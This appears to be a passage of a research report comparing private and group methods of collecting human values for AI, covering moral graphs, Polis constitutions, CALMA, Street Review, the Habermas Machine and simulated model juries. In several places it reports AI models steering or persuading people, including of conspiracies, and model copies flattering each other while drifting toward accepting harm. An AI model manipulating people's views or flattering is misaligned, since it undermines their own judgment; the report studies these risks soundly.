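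These answers may make people seem more willing to defer than they are. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Most people in this survey also expected the procedures to produce results closer to their own opinions, and those who expected this more strongly tended to approve more, although the correlations were below 0.5. In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that rewording the questions made little difference, but approval fell when the people deciding had different moral or political views from the respondent.

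We also can't tell from the results whether people prefer solitary reflection or group deliberation. "Thinking really long" could mean thinking alone or in a group, and the debate was between experts, not among people like Denise. The question was also about good policy rather than personal values. Someone can accept that a democratic vote should decide the law on abortion without adopting the result as her own value, and she may go on campaigning against it.

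Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that approval dropped sharply when they described the same wise and benevolent future but made all the decision-makers AIs. They conclude that people will hand a decision to a procedure as long as they think trustworthy humans control it. An AI that simulated centuries of reflection for Denise, alone or with imagined others, would therefore have to win her trust before she accepted its answer. It might still have to ask her whether she agreed.

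## Which settings have AI projects used, and what did that do to the values collected?

Several AI projects have collected people's values, in settings that range from individual rating of outputs to group discussion. Most recorded only private answers or only group answers, so they can show which values people reported but not how the setting affected those values. Two small projects, CALMA and Street Review, collected both kinds of answer from the same people.

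### Choosing between two outputs alone

The raters developers pay to compare an AI's responses have the least contact with other people. Their choices usually train a reward model, a second model that scores the AI's responses during training. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that a small group of contractors makes these choices, following instructions from an even smaller group of employees. They add that it is hard to tell from the resulting data which value motivated a choice.

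A rater's choice can also mix a value with a prediction. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) imagine a rater, Alice, who compares responses to someone in a health crisis and picks the one she expects to improve the person's chance of survival. If she is wrong about the medicine, her choice is a poor guide to what she wants. Two raters who both care most about keeping the person alive could also choose opposite responses because they expect different consequences, and a developer would mistake their disagreement for a conflict of values.

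Raters may also have no preference, and some training methods cannot use that answer. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes LIVS, a project in Montréal that adapted an image generator to local people's views of public space. Six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity, came out of community workshops and interviews. Eighteen people then made 42,235 comparisons between pairs of generated images, or about 2,300 each. They judged each pair on three of the criteria, picking one image or "neutral" for each criterion.

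The training method needed a single winner for each pair of images, so the project left out neutral answers and let the majority of the three judgments decide. If a rater thought one image was safer and more comfortable but less inclusive than the other, that image won two to one. This treated her as having ranked safety and comfort above inclusivity, though she had never compared the criteria with each other.

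After the training, 25 residents made 2,100 new comparisons between images from the adapted and original generators. They preferred the adapted generator's image 700 times and the original's 300 times, and chose neutral 1,100 times. The adapted generator therefore won 70 per cent of the comparisons in which residents had a preference, but only a third of all comparisons. Neutral answers were more common when the images looked alike, the description behind them was vague, or the criterion depended on something a picture can't show. Like the patients in North Yorkshire who chose "the same priority", a resident who chose neutral may have thought the two equally good or may not have known what to think. Without the neutral option, residents would have had to choose an image every time, and all 2,100 answers would have been recorded as preferences.

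### Alone with a chatbot, then judging strangers' values

To record the values behind people's choices, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that a chatbot might get from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, or someone who wants to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

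A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant alone about how an AI should respond. If she began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it could ask what good thing the rule protects, or ask about a time when she had lived by it. It kept asking what she paid attention to when she made such choices. It used her answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what she pays attention to. She could edit the card until she was satisfied. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card.

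In the second stage, each participant read three short stories about a fictional person who had lived by one card's value and moved to another's, and said whether this person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the result a moral graph, and it had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes.

They used PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, to find the leading values. A value scores well if people think it wiser than other values, and better still if those other values also score well. Suppose the cards for the drinking case include "keep families informed", "protect people from serious harm" and "keep the trust that lets someone ask for help". Ten people judge the second wiser than the first, and six judge the third wiser than the second. The second value wins a simple vote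 count by ten to six. PageRank's usual settings give scores of about 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47, so the third value wins, because it receives much of the second one's support.

In the study, this choice of method affected the ranking of a value called "informed autonomy". It was the most common value in the 60 interviews where a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank order, but it slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. They hope this means that the method finds people with relevant experience without anyone having to select them. One value on one topic is weak evidence for that, but the example shows that researchers can get different leading values from the same answers, depending on how they count them.

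About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their value was placed fairly, even if others had judged a different one wiser. About 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values. But the researchers did not ask participants to write a second card, so we can't tell whether anyone's values changed after they read about other people's.

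The stories are also a problem for the arrows. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants heard a case for only one direction. A skilled writer could probably make the opposite change look wise too. To find out how much the stories matter, the researchers could show half the participants a story that runs from trust to protection and the other half a story that runs the opposite way. If both groups said the person had become wiser, the arrow would depend on the writer. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how easily a convincing story can sway people. When they published, they had not yet trained a model on a moral graph, but they were working on one with a new, larger graph.

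### Votes on other people's statements

In 2023, the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to help write an AI's constitution, which is a short list of principles. A language model uses the constitution to judge which of two responses is better, and the developer trains the assistant on these judgments instead of relying only on human raters. Participants submitted statements on an online platform called Polis and voted on each other's statements, but could not reply to them. Anthropic then built the constitution from statements with broad support.

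Klingefjord and colleagues argue that this kind of process rewards vagueness. They list "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun" among the statements it identified as shared values. Denise and the doctor could both vote for the first, even if one means telling the sister and the other means keeping the secret. A statement specifying when the assistant may reveal a secret would be more useful to a developer, but they would disagree on it. People who never talk to each other also have no chance to discover that they agree only on the words. Klingefjord and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but readers can check their objection against the statements themselves.

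They also made one of the few direct comparisons between settings. They ran two Polis exercises, one repeating the 2023 study and one using their question about abortion, each with a sample similar to the moral graph's. They then asked participants in all three exercises how they felt about the process. On every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy, such as whether people trusted the process, more participants agreed after making a moral graph than after using Polis.

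These ratings do not show that either setting records people's values more accurately. The moral graph process included a personal interview, a card to edit and stories to judge, while Polis had only short statements and votes. Any of these differences could explain the ratings. Someone who has just spent fifteen minutes answering attentive questions about herself may approve of the process even if her card is inaccurate. The researchers also compared only how people rated the two processes, not the values each one collected.

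### Letting the public set the aims and experts write the rules

Konya and colleagues also used votes on statements, but tried to separate people's values from their predictions. They asked the public what an AI should achieve when people consult it about mental health, and left experts to work out how the AI should achieve it. They would ask Alice whether the AI should help people survive a crisis, but not which response would do so.

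About 300 Americans took part in an online dialogue, in which they gave statements and evaluated one another's. GPT-4 then drafted objectives from the statements with the most "bridging" agreement, meaning the lowest level of agreement in any segment of the population. For example, 95 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans might agree with one statement, while 76 and 74 per cent agree with another. If the parties are equal in size, the first statement has the higher average, but the second has the higher bridging agreement, at 74 per cent to 65. The rule protects each segment from objectives it dislikes, but it also makes a value unlikely to survive if one segment cares about it deeply and another rejects it.

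Seven mental health experts then reworked the draft objectives in a two-hour workshop, and about 300 members of the public voted on the new versions. Konya and colleagues kept an objective if its overall support was above 75 per cent and its bridging support was above 66 per cent. The final sets, one for each of three kinds of mental health query, had between 96 and 98 per cent support.

An earlier project with a similar process produced a policy on mental health that 76 per cent supported. Konya and colleagues suspect that support was higher this time because they separated objectives from predictions. This is plausible, since people who want the same outcome can disagree about how to reach it. But objectives are also easier to support because they leave out the trade-offs. Nearly everyone can want an assistant both to keep people safe and to respect their privacy. Removing unpopular objectives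 before measuring support for the set would also have raised the figure.

Only the experts deliberated as a group in this project. Because the public voted only on the experts' versions, we can't tell how the workshop changed what the first 300 people had asked for. Including some of the original drafts in the same vote would have shown whether the public preferred them.

The experts then wrote rules and judged whether each would help or hurt each objective. A rule's score on an objective is the share of experts who think it would help minus the share who think it would hurt, and its overall score is the average across the objectives. Suppose one rule is to alert a relative whenever a user seems to be in danger. If six of seven experts think it would help keep people safe and none think it would hurt, it scores 0.86 on safety. If five think it would damage privacy and none think it would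 help, it scores −0.71 on privacy. With only these two objectives, the average is about 0.07, so the rule looks almost neutral.

That average gives safety and privacy equal weight. Neither the public nor the experts chose that weighting, although the second vote did measure which objectives people preferred. So the project separates values from predictions, but it uses the formula to settle the hardest question about values, which is how much each one counts when they conflict.

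Konya and colleagues used the rules to score an assistant's responses, not to train one. GPT-4o scored how well 65 responses followed the rules, and its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' assessments of the same responses. This shows that an AI can apply the rules much as these experts would, but not whether members of the public would make the same judgments after talking to each other.

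### Two groups discuss a history tutor

In the STELA study (2024), communities evaluated sample conversations with an AI, and researchers derived rules from what they said. The researchers had chosen the samples and the themes beforehand. To give participants more control over what they discussed, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) designed CALMA, a procedure for finding out which qualities a community cares about in an AI. They tried it on an AI tutor for high-school history, with 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 working professionals from India.

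Participants first talked to the tutor alone, on topics of their choice. The students asked about subjects such as the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and the Indian participants asked about colonial rule and Kashmir. Participants then labelled the tutor's responses with the values they saw in them. All the students labelled the same short account of Thanksgiving, in which Pilgrims share a meal with the Wampanoag people. Some called it "factual" or "dry", and others called it "incomplete" or "racially biased".

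Six of the students later met in person, and 12 of the Indian participants met online. The session had the following steps:

1. Each participant privately named and defined the three qualities that mattered most to her.
2. Everyone looked at a map of all the labels, arranged by similarity of meaning.
3. Each participant presented her three qualities to the others.
4. The group discussed them, agreed on a final list with definitions, and ranked its top three and top five.
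5. Each participant privately rated how far she agreed with the group's definitions, and submitted her own ranking again.

Like the dilemma experiments in Munich, this design could show whether people kept the group's answer once they were on their own. Soni and colleagues say they collected the two private rankings to see the effect of the discussion, but they don't publish the comparison. It would need careful interpretation anyway, because before the session they had sent everybody a word cloud in which the group's most frequent labels stood out. Some participants may therefore have moved towards the group before they gave their first "individual" ranking. The study also had no control group that ranked the qualities twice without talking.

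The students' published list has six qualities and the Indian participants' has eleven. Both include empathy, the use of sources and a suitable level of difficulty. The Indian list adds others, such as not being "overly prescriptive" and noticing when a question rests on a false premise. It may be longer because the group ran out of time to merge its items, rather than because its members had more varied values. The Indian group was twice as large and lost time to technical problems, and Soni and colleagues report that the smaller group had more time to work out detailed definitions. In interviews, some of the Indian participants said consensus was hard to reach because the discussion was short, and others blamed their own inflexibility.

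Both groups complained of "bias", so a researcher who counted only labels would have recorded the same value for both. Participants' explanations showed that the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students meant racial bias and cultural framing. Discussion also made a broad label more precise. One participant thought that an American student who asks about "the first President" should obviously hear about George Washington, but that an answer about who invented printing should cover more than the West. A careful interviewer might have drawn out the same distinctions, so the pilot doesn't show that a group was needed to find them.

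The groups were choosing which qualities matter, so a developer can't learn from their list how much of each quality the tutor should have. A group can agree that empathy belongs on the list while some members want a warm tutor and others want a detached one. This resembles what List calls meta-agreement, in which people agree on a dimension but not on a position along it. One participant found it hard to separate the two, recognising a value only by having a position on it.

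### Rating the same streets alone and together

Street Review, another project in Montréal, used discussion to rate streets. It aimed to train a model to predict how residents would rate a street from photographs. In *Street review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) first interviewed 28 residents individually, most of them recruited through community organisations. They condensed the residents' answers into four criteria: accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Inclusivity covers whether different people feel safe, accepted and represented in a place.

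Twelve people then took part in three focus groups. Each person first rated pictures of 20 streets alone, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Each group then discussed the pictures with a moderator and gave a joint rating for each street. The pictures and criteria stayed the same, so a change of question can't explain a difference between the individual and joint ratings, though it could for the residents who put a price on the salt marsh.

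The individual and group ratings differed. Mushkani reports that in several cases discussion led participants to reinterpret a criterion, notice different details in a picture or revise an earlier rating, so a group's rating was not simply the average of its members' ratings. *Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) gives an example from the same study, a site where the individual ratings averaged 2.067 and the group rating was 2.6. Rounded to whole numbers, these are "fair" and "good" on the project's scale. A city could therefore reach a different view of a street depending on which rating it used, though one site is not enough to conclude that groups generally give higher ratings.

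These differences could have several causes. Mushkani and colleagues found that discussion cleared up factual misunderstandings but did not remove differences in values connected to people's identities. For example, if a participant had overlooked a ramp in the picture, someone else could point it out, and she might raise her accessibility rating. But if she said she would feel unwelcome on that street, nobody could correct her in the same way. This fits the pattern in the health trials, where information changed opinions more readily than discussion of moral trade-offs did.

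Mushkani's thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), adds a measure of agreement, the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if raters give each street nearly the same rating and the streets differ from one another, and close to 0 if raters agree no more than they would by chance. Agreement was higher for the group ratings than for the individual ones on all four criteria, and consistently higher for aesthetics than for inclusivity. In a separate exercise, 17 people working alone ranked seven pictures on twelve criteria, and their agreement on "inclusive" was near or below zero.

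The thesis attributes the greater agreement to discussion. But some of it would appear even if nobody had changed her mind, because a joint rating smooths out individual quirks much as an average does. If r is the agreement between single raters, the expected agreement between averages of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With an r of 0.30 and groups of four, this gives 1.2/1.9, or about 0.63. Agreement would more than double even if no one changed her opinion. A fairer test would average the private ratings within each of the three groups, measure how well those averages agree, and compare that with the agreement between the three joint ratings. Only the difference between the two could be an effect of talking, and with three groups the estimate would be very uncertain.

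The session also ended with the joint rating. Without another private rating, we can't tell whether participants believed the rating they had agreed on, and the dilemma experiments disagreed on that question. The reasons participants gave help a little, because someone who says that she now sees the ramp has probably changed her mind.

Mushkani argues that the individual and group ratings are not interchangeable, because people produced them under different procedures and they can justify different things. For example, suppose four members of a group rate a street's inclusivity at 3, and a fifth, who uses a wheelchair, rates it at 1. After discussion, the group might agree on 1, because the others accept that a street that shuts her out isn't inclusive. Or it might agree on 3, because they take inclusivity to be about the general atmosphere. In both cases, a city needs her private rating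 to know that the street fails somebody, and the record of the discussion to know what the group decided "inclusive" should mean.

A joint rating alone would hide such differences, which were not rare. Elderly men, young women and people with impaired mobility tended to rate the streets as less inclusive than other participants did. Mushkani therefore wants cities to record the disagreement that remains after discussion and limit what they use the model for accordingly.

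### Which answers reached the model

Street Review collected both kinds of rating but trained its model mostly on people's individual scores. Mushkani and Koseki averaged the twelve participants' scores within six demographic groups, such as elderly women and people with impaired mobility. The model has 28 outputs: 24 predict each group's score on each of the four criteria, and the other four are overall scores. Each group's average comes from about two people, unless some participants were counted in more than one group, so a prediction of how elderly women see a street may reflect the views of only two women.

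The model reproduced these averages well, accounting for 89 per cent of the variation in ratings at places it had not seen in training. However, this test covered only nine places, 15 per cent of the 60 that had ratings. The project's 15,000 photographs do not make the test larger, because they show the same 60 places from different angles, and every photograph of a place carries the same rating. Mushkani and Koseki then applied the model to about 45,000 street pictures from across Montréal to map the city. The map is therefore based on the judgments of twelve people, averaged before anyone had to defend them.

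Researchers could test how the setting affects a model by training one version on Street Review's private ratings and another on its joint ratings, then looking for streets on which the two disagree. None of the projects above reports such a comparison. Anthropic trained a model on the public constitution, but the public had contributed to it only through statements and votes. Konya and colleagues scored responses but didn't train a model on the scores, and Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet finished their model.

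Soni and colleagues propose future research comparing models trained on what CALMA participants say they care about with models trained on conventional data. Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of discussion, because the data would come from different people doing different tasks, and only one group would have chosen the qualities themselves. To isolate it, researchers would need to train both models on answers from the same people to the same questions.

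Researchers would also collect fewer ratings from groups than from individuals. Twelve people who rate a street separately provide twelve ratings, but in three groups they provide only three, and the discussion takes longer. A model trained on the joint ratings might perform worse than one trained on the private ratings simply because it had less data. Researchers could reduce this problem by averaging the private ratings within each group, so that both models learn from three numbers per street. Or they could ask all twelve people for another private rating after the discussion, so that both models learn from twelve.

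## Can a conversation with an AI, or a simulated group, replace the human group?

Denise's jury took twenty people four days to settle one question about one assistant, and a developer may have thousands of questions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes how patients, experts and advocates in the United States helped rewrite the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new rules, but the process took 20 years. The article relates this problem to Fishkin's "trilemma", in which a process can rarely combine mass participation, equal influence and careful deliberation. For example, an election gives everybody an equal vote but doesn't make anyone think the issue through, while a deliberative poll makes people think but includes only a few hundred of them.

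Researchers have proposed using language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, instead of holding a group meeting. An AI could question people one at a time, pass proposals between people who never talk to each other, or simulate the discussion without any human participants.

### An AI that questions one person

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, propose AI Reflectors. Each person privately writes an open-ended answer to a question, and a language model prompts her to reflect on it. The model may also offer arguments, testimony or facts that count against her view. A language model then synthesizes everyone's considered answers, describing where people agree and where their disagreements seem irreconcilable.

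Denise might write that the assistant should tell the sister because families need to know. The model could ask whether she would say the same if the brother and sister hadn't spoken in ten years, or show her an account by a patient who stopped seeing his doctor after a relative found out about his illness. If she dismissed the account, the model could ask why, which a booklet can't do.

Revel and Pénigaud compare this with a citizens' assembly, which is like a jury but larger and longer. Typically 8 to 13 per cent of the people invited to an assembly accept, while a reflector could in principle include everyone. A person who deliberates privately also has less reason to conform. But members of an assembly, unlike people who each talk to a chatbot, get to know each other, come to see themselves as a group and take responsibility for what they propose. Revel and Pénigaud therefore want the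 synthesis to help people understand what others think, and oppose using it to make binding decisions.

They also argue that an assembly depends on organisers who choose the experts and frame the question, whereas a reflector lets people raise whatever they like. This seems to overstate how much freedom a reflector gives people. Somebody has to write the model's instructions, and a model that asks Denise about trust before safety has already framed the question for her.

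### Could the questioner steer people?

Revel and Pénigaud themselves worry that the AI might interfere with people's thinking, or that people might rely on it too much. Language models can change people's beliefs. Li and colleagues cite research in which conversations with an AI lastingly weakened belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2026 paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. If both findings hold, language models can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones.

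*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on one-sided advice. People chose between two claims about a little-known scientific or technological development, then chose again after an AI consultant argued for one of them. The consultant defended each claim in separate sessions, so it was wrong half the time. The share of correct answers went from 51 to 49 per cent. This could mean that hardly anyone changed their mind, or that nearly everyone followed the consultant, which would also make them right about half the time. When two copies of the AI instead argued for opposite claims, the share of correct answers rose from 41 to 58 per cent.

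An AI that helps people reflect is supposed to ask questions rather than argue, so it may influence them less than one that argues. In the trial by Li and colleagues, which Revel helped to lead, opinions moved in the same direction and by about the same total amount whether or not people had first reflected with the AI. Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people. But the group discussion that followed could have undone some steering, and there would be no such correction if the AI replaced the group. They also warn that their neutral chatbot does not represent ordinary chatbots, which companies build to answer questions.

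Even slight steering could matter if one model questions everybody. Suppose 510 of 1,000 people would keep the brother's secret and 490 would tell the sister. If the model's wording moves a net 30 people towards telling, the result becomes 520 to 480 for telling. A hundred human interviewers might influence people just as much, but some would lean one way and some the other, so their influences would partly cancel out. Questioning more people with the same model would not reduce its bias.

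Researchers could test for steering by randomly assigning people to different models, to the same questions in a different order, or to written prompts with no AI. If the results differed by more than chance, the questioner would be shaping the answers. Matching results would make steering less likely, although models trained on similar text could share a bias.

### An AI that mediates between people who never talk

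Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator and named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher. It works like a mediator who visits each party in a separate room before proposing a deal. Small groups, usually of five people, considered questions about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

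1. Each participant privately writes her opinion and her reasons for it, in about 65 words on average.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate statements that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on the opinion she wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading candidates.
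5. The participants rank these candidates themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, the participants rank those, and then they choose between the original winner and the best revision.

The machine therefore predicts how the group would vote before the real vote. Suppose it predicts that a group of five would prefer "tell the sister only if his life is in danger" to "never tell her" by three votes to two. If it is wrong about one of those three people, most of the group actually prefers "never tell her", but the group may not see that statement. Its supporters could still ask for it in their critiques. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find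 it hard to express their views.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, they chose one participant at random, trained her to write group statements and promised her a generous bonus whenever the group preferred hers. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words to 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The machine did somewhat better than briefly trained members of the public, but we can't infer from this how it would compare with a professional mediator.

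The critiques seem to have helped. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a test with another 245 participants. All of them wrote critiques, but the machine used the critiques for only some of the revisions. Groups ranked the revisions that used critiques higher than those that didn't.

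### Did the mediated groups really agree more?

The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the percentage of a group that disagreed with a position from the percentage that agreed. If four of five people agree and one disagrees, group agreement is 80 − 20 = 60 points. Groups were less divided after mediation by the machine, but not after participants exchanged opinions without a mediator.

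The measure is coarse in such small groups. In a group split three to two in favour, agreement jumps from 20 to 60 points if one person moves from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree", but does not change if someone moves from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree". Support for the majority's position also rose after mediation, as it would if people were conforming. Participants never met, but the statement they had just read gave them a good idea of where the group stood.

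Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of UK residents, and again found less division. Different groups also tended to move in the same direction on controversial issues. The researchers report that bias in the machine does not explain these shifts, although it could have done so because all the groups used the same machine.

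*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out a fairness problem. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but the revisions gave minority views more than proportional weight. This may be desirable when a group wants a statement everyone can accept, but it is a distortion if the statement is supposed to show what the group thinks.

Other critics doubt that the process is deliberation. Revel and Pénigaud point out that for Habermas, people change their attitudes by giving each other reasons, so combining separate statements is no substitute. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* would judge such tools by whether they leave people more capable, not by how fast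 they produce a recommendation.

As a measure of values, the winning statement has the same weakness as a jury's verdict, because Denise might choose it as the best available compromise. But the procedure also collects her private opinion, rankings, critique, and position before and after, which is more than most juries record about each member.

### One statement or several

A mediator can produce a set of statements to represent different parts of a group, rather than a single statement. Revel and Pénigaud describe a related method that does this, called Generative Social Choice. For *n* people and *k* statements, it guarantees that no group of *n*/*k* people would all rate the same omitted statement above every statement in the set.

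Three of the twenty members of Denise's jury voted against its statement. With five statements, the guarantee protects groups of at least 20/5 = 4 people, so it might leave the three without a statement they like. With seven statements, it protects groups of at least 20/7 ≈ 2.9 people, so it would cover the three dissenters if they agreed with each other. In practice, the guarantee depends on how accurately the model predicts people's ratings of each statement.

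Researchers disagree about whether these systems need predicted votes. Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine with parts removed, and the results suggest that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. Revel and Pénigaud hope that a language model could write a good synthesis directly, without reducing people's reasons to scores. They note that participants in the Generative Social Choice project liked statements written that way about as much as those made with predicted votes, but admit that it would be harder to see how such a synthesis came about. Dropping the predictions would also make it easier to include more people, because the Habermas Machine has to fit its predictions to each participant.

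### Simulating the whole discussion

In 2023 the AI researcher Jan Leike proposed training a language model on recorded deliberations and using it to simulate deliberations on new questions. Revel and Pénigaud mention a more recent proposal to simulate citizens' assemblies and use the results to align powerful AI systems with human values. A developer could record a few hundred juries like Denise's, train a model on the recordings, and ask it what a jury would conclude about a mother who hides a diagnosis from her son, which might take only minutes to answer.

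*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, a study that Keshmirian co-wrote, compares how six language models judge moral cases alone and in discussion. The models rated how acceptable it was to break a moral norm for a greater benefit, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the discussions, two or three copies of the same model took turns for six rounds and tried to agree.

On average, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.4 times as great in a group as alone. This is close to the figure for the human groups in Munich, so the simulation might look accurate. The shift came from dilemmas in which somebody directly harms a person, where the odds were about 1.8 times as great. The odds did not change significantly when the harm was indirect.

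*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* argues that the models' ratings rose for different reasons from people's. Human groups were more sensitive to consequences, while some models became more willing to break norms. In the CNI model, both changes make a forbidden act more acceptable when it does more good than harm. When it does more harm than good, sensitivity to consequences makes the act less acceptable, while willingness to break norms makes it more acceptable. Even a simulation that matched people perfectly on the first kind of case could therefore shift in the opposite direction from them on the second.

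The evidence for these differences is weaker than the evidence for the overall shift. When the study pooled all six models, the only significant change on the CNI questions resembled the human one. The differences appeared in individual models, and some were barely significant (p = 0.049 for GPT-4.1). The table shows no significant increase in impartiality for any model, although the paper's text reports that groups became more impartial between people. In the same table, five of the six models became more accepting of direct harm.

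Copies of a model can drift when they discuss a case. In one published discussion, two copies rated a parent's decision to choose one child to bring to a wartime doctor, who would otherwise perform fatal experiments on both of the parent's children. Their ratings went 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. Each reply began by praising the previous message, and none argued for a lower rating. The ratings started below the midpoint of 4, so group polarization would have pushed them lower, but they rose past it. This is only one example, but a human jury would be unlikely to go six turns on this case without an objection.

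The study shows that researchers can't assume a simulated discussion works like a human one just because the average moves in the same direction. It does not show that Leike's proposal would fail, because its models had no training on recorded deliberations and a group of identical copies is a poor model of a jury with different members.

### Why right answers are not enough

Models can also gain from talking to each other. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models from different companies into a simulated chat room. The models first answered alone, then exchanged short messages until they agreed, then answered alone again.

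In one task, the models estimated how many small disks were in a jar, from 14 photographs. Each group's agreed estimate was more accurate than the average of its three original estimates. The individual estimates also improved from first to last, and their mean squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.230 to 0.159. This means the typical error fell from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 2.5, so for a jar of 200 disks, a typical low estimate would rise from about 67 to 80. Showing the models each other's estimates without discussion helped less.

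In another task, they rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had chosen half of the papers for oral presentation and rejected the other half. Discussion brought the ratings closer to the reviewers' decisions, but groups made up of copies of a single model did not gain from deliberating. Copies did change their answers through discussion on the moral dilemmas, but such changes are evidently not always a sign of better judgment.

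Accuracy and faithful simulation are different goals, even on factual questions. Suppose a jar holds 400 disks. A group of people discusses how many there are and settles on 250, while a group of models produces an estimate of 390. The models' estimate is much closer to the truth, but it is off by 140 as a prediction of the people's answer.

Values cause a further difficulty because researchers can't check them against a known answer, as they can when people guess how many objects are in a jar. Combining estimates works when people make different mistakes, which discussion can expose or averaging can cancel. But if Denise rates the importance of keeping confidences at 3 and the doctor rates it at 6, neither is necessarily mistaken, so a simulated group that settles on 5 may have removed a real disagreement.

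The papers are a closer comparison because the standard was a human judgment. But experts assessing research largely share criteria, while people deciding about the brother's secret may not. The conference also took place in 2024, so some of the results might have been in one model's training data, and that model might have passed them on to the others.

Carro and colleagues found that people and models can respond differently to the same kind of argument. They selected people so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two AIs raised the share of correct answers among human judges by 16 percentage points. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall could be chance (p = 0.068). The models had less room to improve because they began with many more correct answers,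 but a faithful simulation would have to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their corrections.

In discussion panels without a diverse mix of judges, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the correct minority had started out more confident. In diverse panels, minorities corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. A developer who simulates a jury with near-identical models could therefore lose the dissenting views that make a jury worth simulating.

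### Comparing a simulated jury with real ones

Researchers could test a simulation by keeping some recorded juries out of its training and having it predict their results. The test would need at least two juries on each question, because two real juries can also disagree. Researchers would also need to check whether the simulation predicts better than assuming that nobody changes their mind.

Suppose two juries of twenty consider the hidden diagnosis, and 27 of the 40 jurors privately favour telling the son before they talk. Afterwards, 15 members of one jury and 13 of the other favour it, which is 70 per cent overall. The simulation predicts 80 per cent. Its 10-point error is no larger than the gap between the two real juries, but assuming that nobody would change their mind gives a better prediction, 68 per cent. On this question, a short survey of people's private views would have told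 the developer more than the simulated discussion did.

A prediction can also match a group's total while being wrong about individual members. Revel and Pénigaud cite a study in which language models that had read an interview of several hours with a person could predict her behaviour with 85 per cent accuracy. That is impressive, given how often people change their own answers. But it does not show that a model could predict how Denise would respond to a bereaved mother she met only after the interview. To test that, researchers would have to interview the jurors, have the model predict what each juror would privately answer after the discussion, and then hold the discussion.

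## How should values meant to guide an AI be collected?

A developer who can't yet rely on a simulated jury has to question real people and decide whether to question them individually, in groups or both. The right choice depends on how the developer will use the answers.

### What the answers are for

Some choices about how an assistant behaves affect only the person using it. If Denise wants hers to be blunt, or to remind her about her pills every morning, nobody else has to agree. It is enough to ask her privately about settings like these, preferably after she has tried them for a week. A group could suggest settings she hadn't thought of, but it has no right to choose for her.

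A developer needs different evidence to compile a list of considerations that an assistant should notice. The list should leave nothing out, so a consideration belongs on it even if only one person mentions it. The developer should use both interviews and focus groups, because each brings up considerations the other misses. It should not ask the focus groups for a consensus, because a group that has to agree will drop items that only one member cares about.

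Researchers also need to record what people mean by each value. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses a dataset called PRISM, found that nearly everyone seems to want truthfulness but that people differ on what makes something true. Julia Li (2026) gives a hospital example in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*: nurses and physicians accept the same ethical principles, but nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and physicians on accurate diagnosis. A developer who merges their answers could lose this difference.

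Rules that apply to all users, such as the one about the brother's secret, need the most evidence because they also bind people who would have chosen differently.

### Does a shared rule need discussion?

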